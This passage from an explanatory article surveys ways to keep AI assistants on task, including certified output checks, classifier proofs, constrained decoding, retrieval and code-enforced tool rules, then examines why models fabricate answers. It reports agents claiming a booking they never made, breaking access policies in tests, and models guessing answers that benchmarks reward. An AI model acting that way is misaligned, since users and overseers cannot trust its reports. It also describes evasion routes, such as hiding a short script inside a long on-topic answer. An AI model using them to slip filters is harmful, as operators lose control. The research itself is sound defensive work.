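The bound still depends on length, so short answers get the weakest protection. In this example, each token of Python multiplies the bound by 0.04, so the bound for three tokens is only 6.4 × 10⁻⁵.

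The bound for the answer about cards is also tiny, at 10⁻¹⁴, even though customers should receive such answers. Any particular sequence of 20 tokens is improbable, because the model could have worded the same answer in many other ways. A small bound therefore means little by itself, and comparing it with how often the main model would normally write that exact sequence helps.

### What the guarantee costs

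Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, newsgroup posts about computer science, and medical questions. The main model was a version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights for the first two subjects and Llama 3 with 8 billion weights for the third. The guides had only 34 to 184 million weights, and training the medical one took about two hours on eight high-end graphics processors. The off-topic text included film reviews, an old translation of the Bible, newsgroup posts on other subjects and general-knowledge questions.

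They set k so that the check rejected 10 per cent of in-domain answers. In each of the three tests, 95 per cent of the off-topic answers then had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰. For the median off-topic answer in the medical test, this bound was about 10²⁴ times lower than the main model's ordinary probability of writing it.

These off-topic answers came from existing datasets. When Llama 3 wrote the answers itself, off-topic answers were harder to tell from in-domain ones. With k set to reject 1 per cent of in-domain answers, the median bound for off-topic answers was 10¹⁰ times higher than the main model's ordinary probability. With one attempt, the check accepts any answer whose bound is above its ordinary probability, so it must have accepted more than half of the off-topic answers. When k was set to reject 10 per cent of in-domain answers, the check still accepted at least a tenth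 of the off-topic ones. That share fell to a tenth or less only when k was set to reject 20 per cent.

An operator is more likely to start from the certificate it needs and then find out how many legitimate questions the assistant would refuse. In the medical test, a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ meant rejecting 15 per cent of in-domain answers. At that rate, a bank's assistant would refuse 1,470 of 9,800 legitimate questions. Allowing five attempts roughly halved the refusals of in-domain questions over much of the range of k, while the bound rose only fivefold. However, the extra attempts take time, and they are useless if the operator has removed the randomness from the model's output, because the model will then propose the same answer again.

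Emde and colleagues also measured how much the certificates lowered scores on PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research. They counted a question as correct only if the main model chose the right option and the check accepted the full written answer. The score was 73.4 per cent without a certificate, 66.7 per cent with a certificate of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7 per cent with one of 10⁻¹⁰.

The results were much worse on the medical and related science questions from MMLU. The score was only 37.1 per cent with a certificate of 1, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1, and 14.1 per cent with a certificate of 10⁻¹⁰. The guide was trained on PubMedQA and gave many of the MMLU answers a low probability, although they were on closely related subjects. A bank's guide trained only on formal help pages might similarly reject correct answers written in a more casual style.

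The main models date from 2024. A newer model would not affect the proof, which applies to any L and G, but it could raise or lower the losses from refusals. The method also needs the main model's probability for every token, which some suppliers of closed models don't provide. Because the check uses the whole answer, the assistant cannot stream its text.

VALID uses the guide only to recognise the domain, which is easier than answering well. Emde and colleagues tried letting the guide, a small model trained only on in-domain data, answer by itself on an artificial task that involved sorting numbers. It produced valid output 60 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with 91 to 93 per cent for the general model.

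### What the bound leaves open

The main weakness is that VALID bounds the probability of each forbidden answer separately, whereas an operator cares about the chance of getting any of them. Emde and colleagues give the example of a system that receives ten requests a second and whose operator can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. They recommend a domain certificate of about 10⁻⁹. At about 315 million requests a year, this is adequate if the list has only one forbidden answer, but with 1,000 on the list it would allow up to 315 forbidden answers a year.

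The true list is far longer than that. As an extreme example, suppose an operator using the probabilities in the worked example raises k from 2 to 4. The Python answer now passes, since its log ratio of 3.32 per token is below 4, and its bound is about 10⁻¹⁶. Suppose also that the main model has ten equally likely choices for each of the 20 tokens, all of them leading to working code. There are then 10²⁰ such answers, each with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and the check accepts them all. The assistant writes Python every time, even though no single answer exceeds its bound.

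Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the bounds over all forbidden answers is not feasible, so an operator still has to rely on how many off-topic answers the check rejects in tests, as with any other filter.

Because the check averages over the length of the answer, it can also miss a short off-topic passage. Suppose the main model writes 180 tokens about cards followed by 20 tokens of Python, with the probabilities from the worked example. The average log ratio is (180 × 1 + 20 × 3.32) ÷ 200, or about 1.23, so the answer passes with k = 2. A user could try to exploit this by asking for a long explanation of card payments with a short script at the end. The experiments used text that was either on topic or off topic throughout, so they don't show how often this would work. Checking each sentence separately might help, but the bounds are weaker for short passages.

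The bound also depends on the quality of the guide. If the guide gives a forbidden answer a high probability, perhaps because its training data included a poem by mistake, the bound on that answer is high too. In the medical test, the smallest of the three guides, with 27 million weights, did clearly worse than the larger ones.

The guide never receives the question, so it can't check whether an answer fits. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax assistant correctly replies "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due. It might give the same reply when asked how often to shower, and the check might accept it. Training the main model to repeat the question's subject in its answer would reduce this problem.

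The certificate doesn't cover whether an answer is true. A guide trained on a bank's documents will probably assign similar probabilities to "The fee is 25 dollars" and "The fee is 35 dollars", so a fabricated fee can pass the check as easily as the correct one. Emde and colleagues expect that their guides often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings.

Some later work bounds the total probability of a bad answer to one question at a time, whereas VALID's bound covers a single answer across all questions. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard method of asking a model the same question many times and using the share of harmful answers to calculate limits on the total probability of harm. The paper's own method searches for harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of those it finds.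 The sum is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the total probability of harm, so it can prove that a model is at least that dangerous but not that it is safe.

### Proving something about a filter

A different approach is to prove that a filter will block every input in some region. For an image classifier, researchers can define a region as all small changes to a picture's pixels. Such proofs are hard with text because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Errors in the calculation also build up over a language model's many layers until the result is too imprecise to use.

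*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by analysing only the last step of a classifier. By that point the classifier has turned the prompt into a list of activations h₁ to h_d. The classifier then multiplies each activation by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b to get a number z, and converts z to a score between 0 and 1. A higher z always gives a higher score, and the classifier flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold.

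The team ran 10,000 prompts known to be harmful through the classifier and drew a box around their activations, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u in each dimension. The lowest z anywhere in the box is

z_min = min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_d l_d, w_d u_d) + b

If even this point scores above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. In a two-dimensional example with weights 2 and −1 and b = 0, h₁ ranges from 1 to 2 and h₂ from 0 to 1. The lowest z is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73, so with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags the whole box. If h₂ can go up to 3, the lowest z is −1 and the score is 0.27, so the proof fails.

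Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, to recognise toxic text. The proof failed for all three, whether they used one large box or several smaller ones around clusters of similar prompts. They call the unflagged parts of the boxes "safety holes".

A hole in a box may not match any prompt that someone could write, because some points in the box may not correspond to any text, and the team can't convert a point back into words to check. But some of the 10,000 harmful prompts also scored below the threshold when the team ran the classifiers on them. A box drawn around all the prompts must include those, so the proof could not succeed for the single large box. In this case, the proof adds little to ordinary testing on the 10,000 examples.

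The team also estimated the share of harmful activations that would score above the threshold. To do this, they fitted bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, rather than boxes, to the activations. The table shows these estimates next to the test results.

| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful prompts caught, of 100 | Lowest score among 10,000 harmful prompts | Estimated share above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
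| **BERT** | 0.48 | 86 | 0.070 | 55% |
| **GPT-2** | 0.37 | 85 | 0.002 | 90% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 0.80 | 100 | 0.003 | 80% |

The Llama classifier caught all 100 harmful prompts in the smaller test but gave at least one of the 10,000 a score of 0.003. This is a good reason to distrust a perfect result on a small test. The estimated shares are harder to use, because they depend on how well the fitted distributions match the real activations. GPT-2 has the highest share, although it was the least accurate of the three classifiers in the ordinary test.

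Lowering the thresholds raised the estimates to 100 per cent for BERT and 98 per cent for GPT-2, but at those settings the BERT classifier also flagged 59 of 100 harmless prompts, and the GPT-2 classifier flagged 83.

The proof covers much less than VALID's. It applies only to the last step of the classifier and to regions around examples the team already had, so a kind of harm missing from those examples gets no certificate. Neither would an off-topic subject missing from an operator's examples.

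### Guarantees from samples

Most of the later work offers only statistical guarantees, which come from testing on a sample. In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) give such a guarantee for an output check that corrects answers while the model writes them. At the end of each claim, usually a sentence, a guardrail model scores the risk of the text so far. If the risk is too high, the software deletes the claim and the main model writes another. The team measures the risk on a set of sample prompts and calculates an upper limit that holds with a chosen level of confidence.

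This took under 5 seconds per prompt, compared with more than 40 for writing ten complete answers and choosing the safest. In a separate test, the risk stayed below the target of 0.10 at every certified setting, even though the prompts included text designed to defeat the model's safety training. But the guarantee assumes that later prompts resemble the sample. The guardrail model also supplies the risk score, so the guarantee doesn't cover harms that the guardrail fails to recognise.

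Similar methods can certify an input filter or a whole system. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) presents a way to word a judge's instructions so that the judge accepts as many harmless prompts as possible while its rate of missed attacks stays below a set limit. The certificate covers neither attackers who adapt to the judge nor changes in the kind of prompts it receives.

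*Lumos* (2025) calculates limits on how often a model behaves safely when a harmful request comes with randomly chosen text meant to get round its training. For Qwen3 4B, the guaranteed share of safe behaviour was between 54 and 79 per cent for seven of ten requests, but the model behaved safely at most 21 per cent of the time for the other three. These limits apply to attacks drawn at random from the same collection, whereas a real attacker can keep using whichever one works.

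## Limiting which answers and actions are available

Besides checking text that has already been written, an operator can decide in advance which answers and actions the model may choose from. If a bank's assistant can send only 200 approved answers, a customer who asks for Python code can't get any, because none of those answers contains code.

The table lists five designs of this kind.

| Design | What the model still decides | What it can no longer do |
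|---|---|---|
| **Approved answers** | Which answer fits the question | Write its own text |
| **Scripted conversation** | What the customer means at each step | Skip a step or invent one |
| **Restricted decoding** | Which permitted output to write | Write anything outside a list or grammar |
| **Answers from retrieved documents** | Which passages matter and how to word the answer | Add unsupported claims, but only if code checks for them |
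| **Tools controlled by code** | Which action to request | Carry out an action that the code denies |

### Approved answers and scripted conversations

The software can give the model the customer's question and a numbered list of approved answers. The model replies with a number, and the software displays the matching answer, or a standard apology if the reply is anything else. The model can still choose badly. If a customer asks about the wire fee to Paraguay, it might pick the answer about domestic wires, which is true but misleading. The list also needs a "none of these" entry, or the model will respond to an off-topic question with the closest match on the list.

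Chatbots with fixed replies are much older than large language models. In mental health, where their record is longest, *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* notes that most earlier studies used them. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* finds that such systems allow control over content but are repetitive and easily confused by ambiguous or unusual messages. Part of the confusion comes from matching keywords, so a language model choosing among the fixed replies should misread fewer questions, though it can't help when nobody has written a suitable reply.

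A scripted conversation, or flow, allows more variety. For a lost card, the flow might confirm the customer's identity, find out which card is missing, block it and offer a replacement. *The Art of Tool Interface Design* (2025) describes flows as state machines, which are programs that are always in one of a fixed set of states. The model can start a flow, fill in details the customer has already given and request the next state, but the program determines which state that is.

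An operator could instead describe the same flow in the system prompt, but the model may then skip steps. In an example from *FlowAgent* (2025), a user says "Just tell me the result of the appointment", and the model might answer without having made the booking. A program can block any report of a booking until one exists, but according to *FlowAgent*, this approach loses much of the flexibility that made a language model attractive. *CoDial* (2025) recovers a little of that flexibility by having a model choose the next step when a conversation strays from the script, but only from the operator's list of available actions, which includes fallbacks.

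Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that a program should control any task whose structure is known. If the job is to summarise eight web pages, a loop in ordinary code visits each page once, whereas a model in charge may visit one twice or stop early. Their agent for operating a computer, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 86.8 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld, a standard test, in 15 steps. The same model scored 72.1 per cent on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. The leaderboard result comes from a different set-up, so program control may explain only part of the gap. Qi and colleagues accept that open-ended work such as brainstorming may go better with the model in control.

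### Restricting the model's output token by token

Restricted decoding, which researchers usually call constrained decoding, acts while the model is writing. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output and sets the probability of all the others to zero. *ChopChop* (2025) gives the test formally. Let ω be the text so far and Φ a rule that accepts or rejects complete outputs. Then ω may stand if

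there is some continuation ω′ such that Φ accepts ωω′

Restricted decoding is sound if every output it produces satisfies the constraint, and complete if it can produce every output that does. Both are easy to achieve for a short list of allowed outputs, because the software only has to compare the text so far with each entry. No program can determine exactly whether an unfinished sentence could still become an answer about banking, so operators use restricted decoding for labels, forms and commands rather than to keep an assistant on topic.

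Restricting a model to a fixed list of outputs can make it choose a poor one. Suppose the permitted outputs are "wire fees", "card fees" and "decline", and a customer asks for a Python script. Without the restriction, the model would start writing code with a probability of 96 per cent, and would choose "wire fees" with 2 per cent, "card fees" with 1.5 per cent and "decline" with 0.5 per cent. Once the software rules out code, the last three probabilities scale up to 50, 37.5 and 12.5 per cent, so the assistant treats the request as a question about fees seven times out of eight.

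A good first token can also lead to a bad output. *GrammarRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that chooses "real" and ends up with "real disaster", which the grammar permits but is the wrong answer. One remedy is to let the model reason freely and restrict only the final output. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) notes that this doesn't help where the restriction applies from the first token, as in requests to other software, and proposes having the model write an unrestricted draft first.

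Restricting the form of an answer does not make its content true. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) finds that errors of meaning remain even when errors of form are eliminated. If the bank restricts a "fee" field to dollar amounts, the field will always contain a dollar amount, even if the model invented it.

### A small example from a word game

In *Less Is More*, Oliveira (2026) describes building an Android game in April 2026 in which players guess a hidden word from hints. The game runs on the phone, so it uses very small models, with about 0.6 or 2.6 billion weights. At first the model wrote the whole puzzle, including the word, its category, a difficulty rating and five hints.

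The model chose words of the wrong length in 30 to 50 per cent of early attempts. Oliveira rewrote the prompt with warnings in capitals and an example of a word that the game would reject, which reduced the error rate to between 10 and 15 per cent. He then moved the choice of word to curated lists, and the errors stopped because the lists had been checked to guarantee that every word was the right length.

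He had already cut the number of fields the model had to fill in. If each of n fields goes wrong independently with probability p, the chance that all are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.2, that chance is 33 per cent for five fields and 64 per cent for two.

In the game's final version, the model receives a word and writes only three short hints about it. If it fails, the game shows fixed hints, such as the number of letters. A hint can still be false or unhelpful, and somebody has to maintain word lists in three languages. The error rates are one developer's estimates for tiny models, and a larger model would count letters better. But the same division of work would suit a bank, where software could insert the wire fee from the price list while the model writes the sentence around it.

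### Answers drawn from retrieved documents

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and passes the best matches to the model along with the question. Operators often add an instruction to answer only from the documents. This is a soft instruction rather than a structural limit, because the model receives the documents as more text and can still draw on anything it learned in training. The search doesn't limit scope much either, since it normally returns the closest documents even when none of them is relevant. Software can decline to answer when no document is similar enough to the question, but that is an embedding filter with the same weaknesses as any other.

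*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models decline to answer when the retrieved documents lack the answer. The team, at China Mobile, started from real business queries in six fields, including law, medicine and finance. In 227 of the 983 cases, the documents are on the right subject but don't contain enough to answer the question. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5, declined in 42.7 per cent of these cases, and the worst, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, in 6.6 per cent.

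Miao and colleagues count every other response in these cases as a hallucination. This may be too harsh, because a model can sometimes answer correctly from memory. But if an operator wants answers only from its own documents, even a correct answer from memory breaks the rule.

Some cases included explicit instructions on what to do when information is missing. These instructions were associated with a significant increase in declining for only 2 of the 13 models, but instructions on handling contradictory documents helped all 13 point out contradictions. Noticing a gap requires judging whether the evidence is sufficient, whereas a contradiction is present in the text. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since the cases with instructions may have differed in other ways.

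All 13 models date from 2025, and some newer ones make the opposite mistake. *MuninAI* (October 2026) reports that Qwen3.6 declined 22.6 per cent of questions with no documents and 74.9 per cent when the software supplied five retrieved abstracts. For Qwen3.8 the share rose from 4.0 to 49.8 per cent. When the search missed the right document, the models declined as if no answer were available, even though they could sometimes have answered from memory. This makes a research assistant less useful, but a bank might prefer it, provided that its search usually finds the right page.

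Training a model to keep to the documents has a similar effect. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), answer accuracy fell with this training from 57.9 to 24.5 per cent for a model with 7 billion weights and from 49.1 to 22.7 per cent for one with 3 billion. Correct answers from memory also count in this test, but the models had learned not to give them, so part of the fall is an intended result of the training.

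An instruction to answer only from retrieved documents becomes a structural limit only if code checks that the documents support the answer. In the strictest version, the model returns only a passage number, and the software displays that passage. Code can also require an exact quotation and search for it in the document, or reject an answer containing any figure that isn't in the retrieved pages. These checks are deterministic, but they can't verify that a paraphrase is faithful, which takes another model with its own error rate. They can also accept a figure that appears in the pages but is wrong for the question, such as the domestic fee quoted for a foreign wire transfer.

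Support in a document doesn't guarantee that an answer is true either. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and found that telling small models to abstain was not enough. A program that checks quotations would approve the wrong answer because the document contains it. The bank can protect against this by keeping its pages correct.

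### Tools that code permits or denies

An assistant acts through tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs. The model requests a tool and supplies the details, but the software controls whether it runs. The simplest limit is to leave a tool out, since an assistant with no payment function can't make payments. A finer limit might allow payments only to people the customer has paid before. On Baracaldo's axes, this is hard enforcement of a strict rule, and it doesn't depend on the assistant following a written limit.

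Writing such rules by hand is slow. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses a language model to translate an operator's written policy into Cedar, an open-source language for access rules from Amazon Web Services. Cedar's software checks the draft rules for invalid syntax and contradictions, and a second model checks whether they match the original text. The first model revises the rules until they pass.

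Once the assistant is running, an ordinary program applies the rules to each tool call. The rules are outside the model's context, so a user who persuades the model to try something doesn't change what the program allows. If the program hits an error, it blocks the action by default. The program would enforce a mistranslated rule just as reliably as a correct one, though, so people still need to read the rules.

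The test used recorded runs of agents working with electronic medical records, and a policy of 88 rules from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026). In that paper, violations of 23 of the rules fell from 23 per cent of ordinary runs to zero with hand-written code in place. The Cedar rules covered more of the policy. Mondl and colleagues replayed the runs and found that Cedar would have blocked 94 to 100 per cent of those in which the agent tried to change a record.

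That result is less reassuring because the figures include ordinary tasks. In one group, Cedar blocked 79 of 84 ordinary runs that tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy the rules enforced, but not how much useful work the agent could still do. The two rules that applied most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before changing anything. Nobody can give that confirmation in a replay, so a live assistant might be blocked much less often, but we can't tell from the study how much less.

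Cedar also has no effect on conversation. An agent that gives bad medical advice in its reply makes no tool call, so Cedar has nothing to block. Cedar keeps no record of earlier steps either, so rules about the order of actions are hard to enforce.

### Violations that the conversation doesn't reveal

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to share a folder of onboarding files with David Liu, a new engineer. The folder holds three files with ordinary names, but one of them, the "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only managers and human resources staff may see. Somebody in human resources put it there temporarily. The employee is allowed to share files and isn't trying to trick anyone. Nothing in the conversation reveals the restriction, so neither a careful model nor a filter that reads every message could detect it.

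Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, built 60 risky cases of this kind and 60 safe ones, and ran five models on them. With no rules, the models broke policy in 95.3 per cent of the 300 risky runs. With general rules in the system prompt, they broke it in 40.7 per cent, ranging from 25 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85 per cent for GPT-5.4 nano. The prompt contained the rules but not the facts needed to apply them, such as which file was restricted, so the models that did well must have relied on caution and guesswork. The prompt also told them to be proactive and not ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised all the rates.

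Searching the outgoing text for violations did worse than putting rules in the prompt. A simple program that looked for sums of money and words such as "salary" caught about 40 per cent of violations, whereas the prompt rules prevented about 57 per cent of violations in risky cases.

Wu and Gong propose an alternative, Sentinel, which keeps a record of people, documents and projects, with the restrictions on each. When the model requests an action, Sentinel applies it to a temporary copy of the record and checks seven rules on the result. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user to clarify. It also keeps track of what the assistant has read. If the assistant reads a partner overview and then a confidential financial report, Sentinel allows both, but it blocks an email to an outside partner that summarises the two.

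Sentinel gave the right verdict on 93.0 per cent of the finished runs. It raised 5 false alarms and failed to block 37 of 304 violations. Of those 37, 24 were in risky cases, so about 8 per cent of the 300 risky runs would still have ended in a violation without a block, compared with 40.7 per cent for rules in the prompt. (In 10 of the 24, Sentinel would have asked the user first.)

The comparison favours Sentinel, because it had every relevant fact and the models had none. The result is as much evidence for giving the facts to whatever makes the decision as for moving the decision outside the model. Wu and Gong also simulated incomplete records. In this simulation, Sentinel caught every violation when the records were complete, 86.8 per cent on average when a tenth of the entries were missing, and 51.6 per cent when half were missing. A company with outdated records should expect a similar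 drop. Sentinel also doesn't check the assistant's written replies, so the assistant could still reveal the pay guidance by describing it.

### When the model has the rules and the facts

Prompt rules do better in *AgentPolicyForge* (October 2026). Without the policy, Claude Sonnet 5 carried out forbidden actions in more than 98 per cent of the test episodes designed to provoke them. With the policy in its prompt, it did so in 13 to 15 per cent. Using a second model outside the agent as a guard did little better, with three such guards letting through 10 to 17 per cent. A guard trained for the task let through about 8 per cent and wrongly rejected 6 to 7 per cent of legitimate requests.

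A written policy can even make models break rules more often. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) had two models draft response plans for 200 real security incidents at a financial company. The models chose from five actions, two of which (disconnecting a computer and restoring one) needed prior approval. The table shows the percentage of plans that broke a rule.

| Model | No policy in the prompt | Policy in the prompt | After a program checked the plans |
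|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 36 | 87 | Close to 0 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 54 | 47 | Close to 0 |

It isn't clear why the policy had such a bad effect on Claude. Naming the restricted actions may have made them more prominent, or the model may have taken the analyst's review of the plan as the approval. The result held when the team repeated the experiment three times, so an operator that adds a policy to a prompt should measure whether it helps.

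The checking program removed 466 unapproved actions. Barbieri and colleagues report that this did not make the plans less useful, because the plans still contained as many of the human analysts' actions as before. But the program removed 431 restorations and 35 disconnections, exactly the numbers of each that only the models had proposed. Removing actions that no analyst took can't lower that measure, so the study shows that the program enforces approval but gives little evidence about whether enforcement makes plans less useful. The incidents also never triggered the rules on required steps and their order.

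### The cost of a fixed set of options

A person has to write every option in these designs and keep it current. If the bank changes its wire fee, it has to update the approved answer, the page the search finds and any rule that mentions the amount. Sentinel needs a record of every document and contact. Much of that information already exists in company systems, as Wu and Gong point out, but somebody has to connect those systems.

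Customers also notice rigidity. Woebot, a therapy chatbot from 2017 that seems to have kept relying on scripts, closed in 2025. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* attributes this to both regulatory uncertainty and a preference for more adaptive systems, so the closure is only weak evidence against scripts. A rival, Wysa, moved from scripts to generated text inside a fixed framework.

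Unforeseen requests are harder to handle. If a customer asks to split a disputed payment between two cards and no flow covers it, a strict assistant has to refuse or pass the customer to a person, even if the request is reasonable. An operator can reduce such refusals by listing what is forbidden and allowing everything else. The Cedar rules in the medical test seem to work this way, since they include one named "default_allow". This approach keeps the assistant more useful, but it also allows harmful actions that the operator didn't foresee.

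Rules can also be too strict. In field testing, Mondl and colleagues found that developers tend to switch the protection off entirely when the rules stop an agent from doing its job. A bank would probably do better to reserve strict rules for actions such as payments, where a mistake is expensive and the permitted cases are easy to list, and let the model explain in its own words how a credit card works.

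## Why questions at the edge of the training data get fabricated answers

Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant how long the warranty lasts on a kettle from a small manufacturer. The assistant replies that the kettle has a one-year limited warranty, which covers defects in materials and workmanship but not normal wear. The question is at the edge of the model's training data, which contained thousands of warranties but not this one. A topic filter lets the question through because it is within the assistant's scope.

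Almost all of the answer is standard wording. Warranties for small appliances repeat the same phrases in much the same order, so the model gives those words a high probability whatever the brand. Only the length of the warranty depends on a fact about this kettle. If 60 per cent of similar warranties in the training data last one year, 30 per cent last two and 10 per cent last three, the model will probably give "one year" a probability of around 60 per cent. The sentence reads equally smoothly whichever length the model writes, so the customer can't tell which words were a guess.

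Even a correct guess is a fabrication, because nothing the model has learned about this kettle supports it. Researchers usually call fabricated answers hallucinations and count only the wrong ones, so their figures leave out lucky guesses.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary statistical error is enough to explain fabricated answers. The team, mostly from OpenAI, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

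Their argument starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They assume that all of this text is true and show that the model will still produce falsehoods. Let V be the set of valid texts the model might write and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each. Any such model can also serve as a classifier, by treating a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. To test the classifier, take half the examples from the training distribution and half at random from E. Then

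error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the cut-off and their share of the training text.

Suppose the classifier accepts a share m of the errors and rejects a share q of the true texts, so its error rate is (m + q)/2. The model gives each of the m|E| accepted errors a probability above 1/|E|, so together they have a probability of at least m. The rejected true texts make up a share q of the training text, so a calibrated model also puts about q of its probability below the cut-off of 1/|E|. There are at most |V| true texts below the cut-off, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability. The rest goes to errors. The model's total probability of producing an error is therefore at least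 m + q, which is twice the classifier's error rate, less the two corrections.

For example, a classifier that accepts 10 per cent of errors and rejects 20 per cent of true texts has an error rate of 15 per cent. The model behind it must write errors about 30 per cent of the time. The corrections are small for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know".

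Birthdays are also hard to classify because they follow no pattern. A person's name doesn't reveal the date, so a model can't tell the right date from the wrong ones if the birthday was missing from its training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens by adapting a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which uses the facts seen only once to estimate how many were never seen. If 20 per cent of the birthday mentions in a large sample concern people who appear only once, then about 20 per cent of further mentions will concern people who have not appeared at all.

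With s for the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and N for the number of examples, their bound for birthdays is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

This holds with at least 99 per cent probability. If s is 20 per cent, the bound is about 15 per cent for ten million examples and 19 per cent for a billion, minus δ in both cases. The bound assumes that people ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. A shop whose customers mostly ask about obscure products should expect more errors.

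A kettle's warranty is easier to guess than a person's birthday because most warranties are alike. But a model still has to guess any details of the warranty that don't follow from the common pattern, just as it would guess a birthday.

Fabrication is still avoidable in a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer the questions in its database, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never fabricate. But pretraining rewards imitating human text, and such a program would imitate it poorly.

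Not all false answers come from missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, often partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but not lower it.

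Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 20 per cent chance of guessing each of the remaining 30 correctly. The model that abstains on those 30 scores 70. The one that guesses gets about six more right and scores about 76, but it also gives about 24 false answers. A developer choosing by score would pick the model that fabricates.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

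p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p/(1 − p) is greater than t/(1 − t). Since p/(1 − p) rises with p, answering raises the expected score exactly when p is greater than the target, t. The table applies this rule to the kettle, where "one year" has a 60 per cent chance of being right.

| Confidence target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering "one year" |
|---|---|---|
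| **0** | 0 | 0.6 |
| **0.5** | 1 | 0.2 |
| **0.75** | 3 | −0.6 |
| **0.9** | 9 | −3.0 |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. With that penalty, the model that guesses on 30 questions would score 76 − 72 = 4, and the one that abstains would still score 70.

Stating the target lets the same model answer freely on one test and cautiously on another. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt the rule because developers can easily ignore a separate hallucination test. They add that a search tool doesn't remove the problem, because a test without penalties still rewards guessing when the search fails.

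Their evidence here is an analysis of how benchmarks score answers. They did not test whether changing the scoring reduces fabrication, so the size of the effect on large commercial models is uncertain.

### Is fabrication built into the architecture?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) argues that better scoring cannot cure fabrication because a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, extends patterns in text and has no access to the world the text describes. Where the training data is sparse, it fills the gap with whatever fits the pattern. In their view, nothing inside the model corresponds to not knowing, and "I don't know" is just another phrase it produces when the context resembles the text where it learned that phrase.

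The Licensing Oracle is a separate program that checks each of an assistant's answers against a structured database and forces the assistant to abstain if the answer fails. On questions about philosophers and American rivers, it let through no false answers, which prompting and fine-tuning alone reportedly did not achieve.

The experiment is good evidence for an external check where a complete and correct database exists. It provides little evidence about whether a model can learn to abstain, because a checker that passes only verified answers would produce the same result with any model. The setup also resembles the database program that Kalai and colleagues give as an example of a system that never hallucinates. Most shops don't have a verified entry for every question a customer might ask about every product.

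The two papers agree on more than the rebuttal suggests. Kalai and colleagues also trace false answers to pretraining, and they use incentives to explain why these answers survive later training. The papers disagree mainly about whether a model can learn to abstain on the right questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov are probably right that abstention learned from examples will sometimes fail, but experiments on fine-tuning suggest that this abstention can match a model's gaps in knowledge quite closely.

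### What fine-tuning teaches about unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) report the clearest of these experiments in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. Before fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, they measured how unfamiliar each question was to it. For trivia questions, they gave the model a few solved examples, sampled 12 answers to each question and counted the wrong ones.

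They propose that fine-tuning teaches different things on familiar and unfamiliar questions. If the model already links a question to its answer, fine-tuning mostly teaches it to state that answer. Otherwise, the model can still reduce its training loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. It then falls back on this "blind guess" whenever it receives another unfamiliar question.

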